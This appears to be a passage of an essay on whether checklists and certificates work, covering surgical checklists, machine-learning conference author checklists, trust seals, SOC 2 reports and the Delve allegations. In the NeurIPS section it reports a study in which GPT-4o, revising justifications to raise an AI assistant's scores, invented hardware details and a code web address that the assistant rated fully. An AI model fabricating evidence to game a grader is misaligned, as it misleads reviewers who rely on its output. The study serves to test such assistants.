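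Evidence from elsewhere supports the doubts. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where teams fully completed the checklist in only 39% of operations after it became mandatory. Colorado hospitals reported that using a checklist was standard practice, but a statewide survey suggested that use was inconsistent. Trained observers then watched 854 operations at ten hospitals and recorded whether teams carried out each part of the checklist. *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado* (Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues, 2015) reports that compliance fell short and differed between surgical specialties.

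One visit by observers may not be enough, because people tend to be more careful when someone is watching. *Reality check of using the surgical safety checklist* (Sendlhofer, Lumenta and colleagues, 2018) describes repeated audits at an Austrian university hospital in 2015 and 2016. Independent observers followed teams through all three stages of the checklist, rated their compliance on a four-point scale and reported possible improvements after each audit day.

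### Why the checklist did so little in Ontario

Staff ticking boxes without doing the checks, the ritualized compliance that sociologists describe, could explain much of the result. If teams in Ontario actually completed the checklist in 39% of operations, as in the Dutch hospital, and each completed checklist cut the risk of death by 47%, the average fall in the first study, deaths would have dropped by about 18%. The Ontario data cannot rule out a drop of that size. By the same reasoning, complications would have dropped by 14%, but the data are consistent with a drop of at most about 10%. Urbach and colleagues took complications from administrative records, which may have hidden some of the improvement.

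At the Dutch hospital, the odds of death fell by 77% among patients whose teams completed the whole checklist and did not fall among the rest. Much of this gap probably comes from differences between the patients rather than from completing the checklist. For example, a team may skip items in an emergency, when the patient is already more likely to die.

The follow-up may also have been too short for teams to learn a new routine. But Urbach and colleagues got similar results with longer follow-up, and Haynes and colleagues had started counting in the first week of use. If the checklist can work that quickly, three to six months should have been enough to see some effect, unless teams take longer to adopt a routine imposed on them.

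A low starting death rate doesn't explain Ontario's result well. About 61% of Ontario's operations were outpatient procedures, compared with about 10% in the first study, so its death rate may have been too low to fall much. But the death rate among Ontario's emergency patients was 4.51% before the checklist and 4.12% after it, a relative fall of about 9%. That was much the same as the fall for all patients, and also not statistically significant.

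Poor introduction of the checklist is a harder explanation to dismiss. In the first study, each hospital had a local leader, support from management, feedback on its weak points and a visit from the main researchers. In Ontario, 97 of 101 hospitals ran some kind of educational program, but the province did not require formal team training. The only other studies that found large benefits either combined the checklist with extensive team training or used a much longer set of checklists covering the whole hospital stay. Careful introduction therefore seems to help, although these studies can't separate the effect of the checklist from that of the training. Enthusiasm alone was apparently not enough, since hospitals that adopted the checklist early did no better than those that waited.

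The first study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff who knew about the study may have taken more care. Haynes and colleagues found that the presence of an observer did not explain the improvement, but teams without an observer also knew about the study.

### Which part of the checklist helped

Haynes and colleagues measured compliance by tracking six steps, including checking the patient's airway, giving antibiotics on time and counting the sponges. Complications fell sharply at two of the hospitals where teams did not complete all six steps more often, which suggests that the checklist did not work only by getting teams to complete those steps.

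At one hospital in a high-income country, teams completed all six steps for 94% of patients before and after they adopted the checklist, yet the complication rate fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The new team briefings, which the researchers required but could not measure, may have caused the drop, or teams may have taken more care during the study.

At the other hospital, in a poorer country, no patient got all six steps in either period, yet complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%. The share of patients who got timely antibiotics rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The hospital still scored zero on the combined measure because nobody there recorded an airway check after the hospital adopted the checklist.

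An overall compliance score can thus miss the step that matters most. A hospital that reported only whether staff completed all six steps would have appeared to fail completely, even though its patients were doing far better.

### What authors declare at machine-learning conferences

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. The 2024 version has 15 questions on topics such as code, error bars, licenses and harm to society. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable and justify each answer. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints the guidelines. According to these, "no" is acceptable for open code, but reviewers will not look kindly on a "no" to some other questions, such as whether others could reproduce the results.

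Authors can answer the same question differently in the same situation. Two papers had not yet released their code but promised to do so. *Avi* (2025) answers "yes" to the question on open access because the paper "will provide" it, while *Interpreting Chest X-rays Like a Radiologist* (2025) answers "no". Anyone counting yes answers would conclude that *Avi* was more open.

In the most direct comparison of answers with papers, Liu and Shah (2023), in *ReviewerGPT?*, checked 119 yes answers from 15 papers submitted to NeurIPS 2022. One of the researchers read each paper and agreed with 103 of the answers (86.6%). One of the other 16 was a yes to having discussed possible negative effects on society, but the passage in the paper described only the benefits of the work.

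That 86.6% is probably too high, because the reader had seen the authors' answers and accepted them when the subject was unfamiliar or the paper did not mention the matter. But some mismatches may have appeared only because authors revised their papers later. The study also left out the "no" answers, so it can't give the predictive value of a "yes".

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has a similar checklist with 23 questions, and one of its main conferences, EMNLP, published the answers for all accepted papers in 2025. Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected 73,922 answers from 3,214 papers. In the main track, they judged 44.9% of the explanations for a "no" to be poor or in bad faith, often because authors had written almost nothing. About 6% of the checklists contained contradictions, such as a general question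 answered one way and its follow-up questions another. A likely reason for such carelessness, according to *ConfReady* (Galarnyk, Routu and colleagues, 2024), is that authors often fill out the checklist at the last moment.

These faults show that many authors make little effort, but they don't measure how many "yes" answers are false. A careless "no" may be more reliable than a careful "yes", because authors gain little by denying something they have done. Jinnath and Zhao cite an earlier study of 10,405 submissions in which papers with more "yes" answers were accepted more often. This may be because better papers can truthfully answer "yes" more often, but authors who notice the pattern have a reason to tick "yes". Some authors in that study gave the same answer to every question.

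### The AI checklist assistant

Before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline, authors could submit a draft to an assistant built on GPT-4. For each checklist question, the assistant read the paper and the author's answer and justification. It reported either no significant concerns or a need for improvement, and only the authors saw the results.

Authors submitted 234 drafts, including some repeats. The assistant marked every draft as needing improvement on at least eight of the 15 questions, and more than half on at least 12. Warnings this frequent do little to distinguish careless checklists from careful ones. Of the 63 authors who answered surveys both before and after using the assistant, 70% found it useful and 70% planned changes. Of the 52 survey responses that described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 of excessive strictness.

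Authors often described changes to the checklist itself. Fourteen planned to write better justifications, while six planned to add details about their experiments, data or computing. When authors resubmitted a paper with new justifications, more than half of the justifications were at least twice as long as before. Longer justifications can help reviewers find information in the paper, but they don't improve the research.

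Goldberg and colleagues then tested whether rewriting only the justifications, and not the papers, could raise the assistant's scores. They had another model, GPT-4o, revise the justifications in up to three rounds using the assistant's feedback. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. GPT-4o fabricated some details. It described hardware that the paper never mentioned and made up a web address for the code, and the assistant gave these answers full marks.

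The researchers designed the assistant to help authors, not to catch cheats, and it could not open links. A newer model that could open links would catch an invented address, but it would still have trouble with an invented description of hardware, because the paper may contain nothing that contradicts the description.

Liu and Shah's results give a better idea of what an AI reader can contribute when it does not see the author's justification. GPT-4 gave a different answer for 12 of the 16 yes answers that the human reader had rejected, and for nine of the 103 that the reader had accepted. Reviewers who checked all 21 disagreements would have found most of the errors, along with nine false alarms. GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, which would probably do better.

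### Running the code

A link to code is easier to check than a claim about ethics. *Position* (2026) searched the papers of five large AI conferences for links and found public code for around half of them, though some links were dead and many papers with training code did not provide the trained model. *ReproBridge* (2026) ran the code for 36 selected papers from ICML 2026. Of 1,463 results in the papers' main tables, 70.3% were numerically compatible with the results of these runs. The rest include results that differed and results that the researchers could not obtain, for example because the code failed or needed too much computing power. Neither study compared its findings with the authors' checklist answers.

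The organizers of STAI-X 2026, a smaller conference, did use the authors' answers. For each table or figure, authors had to give the command that produces it, the expected output and the acceptable margin of error, and say whether others could reproduce all, part or none of it. An AI agent then tried to run the code for 133 results from 36 accepted papers. Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) describe the process in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*.

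The agent got output for only 48 of the 133 results. It marked 68 of the other 85 as needing no fix, often because the authors had disclosed a limit such as private data or a long running time. After human review, the organizers raised 20 issues with ten papers, including missing code and differences between the code and the paper. A paper with an open issue could not appear in the proceedings, so authors had a strong reason to respond. Reviewers eventually closed all 20 issues, although full reproduction remained unverified in some cases.

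Dong and colleagues also reran the audit on those ten papers with blank checklists. The agent asked for changes in 71.8% of its assessments, compared with 58.1% when it had the authors' answers. The answers may have prevented unfair requests by explaining real limits, or they may have led the agent to drop valid requests. The difference in rates cannot show which happened, but the trial at NeurIPS is a reason to take the second possibility seriously.

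Even if a paper's code runs, it may not have produced the published numbers. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, point out that someone who fabricated results can tick "yes" on every checklist item. They want an independent service to record each experiment as it runs and sign the record with a key the researchers do not hold. They have built such a tool, so they have an interest in the idea. Such a tool would detect numbers changed after the run, but not a researcher who ran many experiments outside it and recorded only the best one.

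### Checklists for AI compliance

A company that ticks off safety steps before releasing an AI system is in much the same position as the Ontario hospitals. If regulators require a checklist and publish completion rates, nearly every company will probably report close to 100%, and the rates will be almost useless for judging any one of them. Regulators would learn more by spot-checking a few items.

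The possible benefits of the surgical checklist are less likely to carry over. Surgical teams go through it aloud just before the steps it covers, so someone may remember to give a drug or a nurse may raise a concern. Having a compliance officer fill in a form after the engineers have finished provides neither benefit. Like a datasheet, an AI checklist would have a better chance of improving the work if the engineers went through it together before training or releasing a model.

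As with safety cases, researchers would struggle to measure the effect on outcomes. More than 200,000 operations in Ontario were too few to establish whether a fall of 0.06 percentage points in the death rate was real. AI companies release far fewer systems and have no agreed measure of harm comparable to the death rate. For now, researchers will mostly have to check whether individual answers are true.

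Answers on an AI checklist are easier to verify than answers on a surgical one, because an auditor with access can rerun a test on a saved copy of a model, while nobody can repeat an operation to see whether the team counted the sponges. To make the rerun possible, the checklist should require the command, the data, the expected result and the margin of error, much as the STAI-X checklist did.

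## Security certificates and website trust seals

A customer who cannot check a company's claims may look for a certificate or seal from an outside certifier, much as a job applicant in New York can look for an independent bias audit. The certifier is often a private business, and the company that wants the certificate pays it, so the certifier may lose business if it rejects the company.

### Why a cheap seal attracts the wrong buyers

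Adverse selection happens when the people who most want a deal are the ones the other side should trust least. Reckless drivers, for example, have more reason than careful ones to buy generous insurance.

Trust seals can also attract the sites that least deserve trust. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a seal costs $5,000 a year. A famous shop would gain only $2,000 from it because customers already trust the shop, while an unknown site that plans to sell its visitors' email addresses would gain $20,000. If the certifier approves everyone who pays, only the unknown site buys the seal. If the certifier rejects 90% of such sites and keeps their fees, the unknown site can expect to gain only $2,000, which is less than the fee, so it has no reason to apply.

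A worthless seal might survive even though customers should eventually learn to ignore it, after which nobody would pay for it. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, suggests that some customers may never learn and that others learn slowly, so dishonest sites can benefit for years from the good name of a seal's early members.

### TRUSTe seals compared with how sites behaved

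In the 2000s, TRUSTe sold the best-known privacy seal on the web, which Microsoft and eBay displayed. Sites paid up to $7,999 a year and mostly assessed their own practices. TRUSTe received 3,416 complaints from users after January 2003 and, by Edelman's count, concluded that none required a site to change anything.

To find out how sites behaved, Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose programs visited websites automatically. The programs entered a different email address in every form they found and counted the messages that arrived. They also used separate virtual computers to install the software that sites offered and scan for spyware. Other tests checked for scams, excessive pop-ups and links to bad sites. Edelman compared the results with the member lists of TRUSTe and a stricter competitor, BBBOnLine, for about half a million of the most popular sites.

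| Seal | Sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites among them | Rate among sites without the seal |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 924 | 50 (5.4%) | 2.5% |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 287 | 3 (1.0%) | 2.5% |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. About 0.17% of trustworthy sites carried the seal (*a* in the formula for predictive value), compared with about 0.38% of untrustworthy sites (*b*). Most sealed sites were trustworthy, but a visitor who used only sealed sites would have run a higher risk than one who ignored the seal.

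The gap could have arisen because sites with forms and downloads have more ways to fail the tests and may also be more likely to buy a seal. When Edelman compared only such sites, the gap was smaller but still statistically significant.

BBBOnLine required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau, have a satisfactory record of handling complaints and meet about three dozen rules. Only three of its 287 sites were bad, which is better than average but weak evidence, because a group that size would have three or fewer bad sites about 7% of the time even if the true rate were 2.5%. Among sites with forms or downloads, Edelman estimated that those with the BBBOnLine seal were more likely to be bad, though that result is not statistically significant either. The safest conclusion is that the stricter seal avoided the clear adverse selection found at TRUSTe. The seal was also slow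 to issue. BBBOnLine had granted only 631 privacy seals and had a backlog of applicants, and it later closed the program to new ones.

Edelman also found that TRUSTe's membership got worse over time. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy, compared with 1.8% of members in January 2000 and 3.4% in January 2006. But Edelman judged each site's earlier behavior by its later behavior, so the early figures are too low if many untrustworthy early members had since shut down or reformed.

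### Did Edelman measure the right thing?

TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was a monitoring tool, not an authority on privacy, and that it sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. TRUSTe's rules did not restrict how many emails a site could send, so a site could flood its visitors with messages and still deserve the seal. Edelman's comparison therefore shows that the seal was a poor guide to spam and spyware, but not that TRUSTe issued seals to sites that broke its rules. In *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, Edelman argued that most users would side with SiteAdvisor when the two disagreed. He is probably right, though he disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

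TRUSTe also disputed some of Edelman's examples. It had listed one of the four sites he named, FunWebProducts, as a member by mistake and had never certified it. Two others had since left the program, and TRUSTe said the fourth would have to submit its software. Errors in the member list could have inflated the result, but they would have to account for about 28 of the 50 untrustworthy sites to bring TRUSTe's rate down to that of other sites.

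### Yearly checks that TRUSTe skipped

TRUSTe promised to recheck its members every year. In 2014, the FTC alleged that the company had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe settled for $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The following March, the FTC (2015) approved a final order that forbids TRUSTe from misrepresenting how it certifies companies or which companies take part.

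TRUSTe said the reviews it missed made up less than 10% of those scheduled and involved customers with multi-year contracts, according to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). It added that 90% of these customers had two-year contracts, so it had reviewed them every other year.

When TRUSTe missed a yearly review, a site could start selling visitors' data a month after passing its previous one and keep the seal for almost two years without anyone noticing. The missed reviews do not show how many sites did anything like this, but visitors who relied on TRUSTe's promise of a yearly check were sometimes relying on a check that had not happened.

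### What a SOC 2 report contains

Businesses that buy software, including AI products, now often ask the seller for a SOC 2 report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the rules for these reports.

The seller's management describes its systems and lists its controls, the measures that protect customers' data, such as deleting the data when a contract ends. Management also signs a statement that the description is accurate. An independent accounting firm then designs tests of the controls, examines the evidence, and reports the result of each test along with an overall opinion. For a Type I report, the firm judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. For a Type II report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often several months.

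A SOC 2 report combines a self-declared label with an outside auditor's opinion of it. It covers only the controls that management listed. Security is always included, but other areas, such as privacy, are optional. An AI company can earn a clean report for its data security even if its model often produces fabricated information.

Much of this detail doesn't reach customers. The full report is usually confidential, so companies display a badge or a "trust page" that lists their security measures. Some also publish a SOC 3 report, a short public version that Sensiba's *Understanding SOC 3 Reports* describes as a "seal of assurance" for websites and marketing. Even buyers who get the full report may not study it. Corporate Compliance Insights describes purchasing teams that demand a SOC 2 report, relax once they have it and move on.

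### The allegations against Delve

Delve sells software that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certificates, and it advertised that AI made the process much faster. In March 2026, DeepDelver, an anonymous group of former customers, accused the company of faking compliance. The group based much of its case on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft audit reports (DeepDelver, 2026, *Delve*).

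By DeepDelver's count, 493 of the 494 SOC 2 files contained the same sentence about security software. This is the best-known figure from the accusation, and it is often misunderstood. Corporate Compliance Insights, for example, wrote that 493 of 494 reports were nearly identical. Companies using the same template could easily share a sentence and still have very different audits. Some entries in the spreadsheet were tests filled with random letters, so the number of files may not equal the number of customers.

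The test results are better evidence. DeepDelver reports that all 259 Type II drafts gave the same conclusions, with the same word missing from one of them. According to every draft, no customer had left during the audit period, so the auditor could not test whether the company deleted departing customers' data. If each company had a 5% chance of losing a customer in that period, the chance that none of the 259 lost one would be about one in 600,000. If DeepDelver's count is right, this conclusion almost certainly came from a template. Some drafts contained the auditor's verdict before the company had described its own systems.

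DeepDelver also alleges that Delve supplied fabricated evidence. It says customers could accept ready-made minutes of board meetings that never took place and a risk assessment with ten standard risks. It also says Delve marked training and device checks as complete for employees who had done neither. One customer's trust page listed many security measures before the company had done any work, and the list was the same when the process ended. It included data recovery exercises that the company says it never carried out.

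DeepDelver's members are not neutral witnesses and may want to shift the blame. By their own account, they adopted policies they knew were false and kept quiet when Delve's software gave false answers to a buyer's security questions. But their account also shows how a buyer can check a seller's security without relying on the badge. Many of the businesses they sold to never looked at the report, while stricter ones asked for documents such as the results of a penetration test, in which experts try to break into a system. The company had never had such a test, and it lost several deals because it was stuck in security reviews.

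### Delve's denial and what others have confirmed

Delve denied the accusations in Delve's *Response to Misleading Claims*.

| Subject | DeepDelver's allegation | Delve's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor's conclusions | Delve writes them before an auditor sees any evidence | Independent auditors test the controls and issue the final reports |
| Shared text | Delve generates the reports from its own template | Standard controls make overlap normal, and auditors supply the templates |
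| Ready-made board minutes | Fabricated evidence | Starting points that customers must review and edit |

Delve's explanation accounts well for identical controls but not for identical test results. Even if the auditors supplied the template, they should not have known before testing that no customer would leave. Delve's stronger point is that the leaked files were drafts, which the auditors could have corrected after doing their own tests. DeepDelver replies that the final reports it compared, including those of two named companies, differed from the drafts only in the auditor's signature. Someone with access to many final reports and the auditors' working papers could settle this.

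Delve's founders were later more apologetic. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Kaushik wrote that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve was removing audit firms that did not meet its standards and halting any automation that interacted with audits. Kaushik did not admit to fabrication. He accused an attacker of buying Delve's product under false pretenses, stealing the spreadsheet and running a smear campaign. Even if he is right about how the files got out, that does not make them fake, and he himself calls the spreadsheet Delve's own.

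Outsiders have confirmed some of the consequences but not the central accusation. The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported that the startup investor Y Combinator had removed Delve from its program, which Delve's co-founder Selin Kocalar described as "parting ways". Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reported that several customers, including the AI coding company Lovable, had announced they were moving to competitors. These decisions show a loss of confidence in Delve, but an investor or customer can leave without establishing what happened.

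The accounting profession has responded mainly with a conditional promise of action and general guidance. In a notice about allegations against a compliance vendor, the AICPA promised action concerning its members if auditors turned out to be unlicensed or to have broken professional standards, according to Lema AI's *The gap in AICPA peer review for new CPA firms*. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes AICPA guidance for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work, on the risks of doing SOC 2 audits in large numbers. CertPro reported that the AICPA planned to expand its oversight of those reviews from June 2026. None of these responses is a finding against Delve or its auditors.

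ComplianceHub.Wiki connects Delve to a class action over a data breach at Mercor, a company that works for AI developers, but a lawsuit also begins as allegations. In May 2026, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* (2026) still described the accusations against Delve as allegations.

Some of Delve's customers may already have had good security. One of them, the software company Scape, wrote in *Our response to the Delve compliance report* (2026) that its controls existed independently of Delve. If DeepDelver is right, though, careful and careless companies could have received the same report, so a buyer could not have used it to tell them apart. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that the companies that relied on flawed certificates may also bear the legal liability.

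### When the seller pays the auditor

Edelman argues that certifiers have little short-term reason to raise their standards, because stricter rules would drive away paying members. But BBBOnLine also charged the sites it certified, up to $7,000 a year, and its seal did not show the clear adverse selection found with TRUSTe's. A certificate can therefore still have value when the seller pays for it, although payment creates pressure to approve. Strict rules or a reputation worth protecting may counteract that pressure.

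*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that tested what happens when that pressure is reduced. Gujarat required certain factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Under this system, auditors reported that about 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when the true share was about 59%. A favorable report was almost useless for identifying clean factories, because at most 44% of the factories that received one could have been within the limit (41 out of every 93), compared with 41% of all factories.

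For two years, the researchers and the state regulator applied new rules to about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They randomly assigned an auditor to each of these plants and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool. A second team repeated some measurements, and in the second year auditors earned more if their reports were accurate. Auditors under the new rules were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit. The plants they audited also polluted less, presumably because they could no longer count on a favorable report.

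The experiment changed several things together, so it can't show how much of the effect came from the payment, the random assignment or the repeated measurements. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than many security controls. A second team can measure emissions from the same chimney, but it may struggle to confirm whether a board meeting took place six months ago.

Delve's response to the scandal changed less than the Gujarat rules did. Delve offered customers a free second audit, a free penetration test and direct contact with the auditors. Direct contact would make it harder for Delve to write an auditor's conclusions unnoticed. But Delve would still introduce the auditor and pay for the audit, so an auditor who wanted more work would have a reason to please Delve.

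Peer review is closer to Gujarat's second team, but Lema AI points out that a new accounting firm can sell audits for some time before its first review. The AICPA could shorten that delay and have reviewers repeat a few tests, for example by checking whether a departed customer's data is still on the company's servers.
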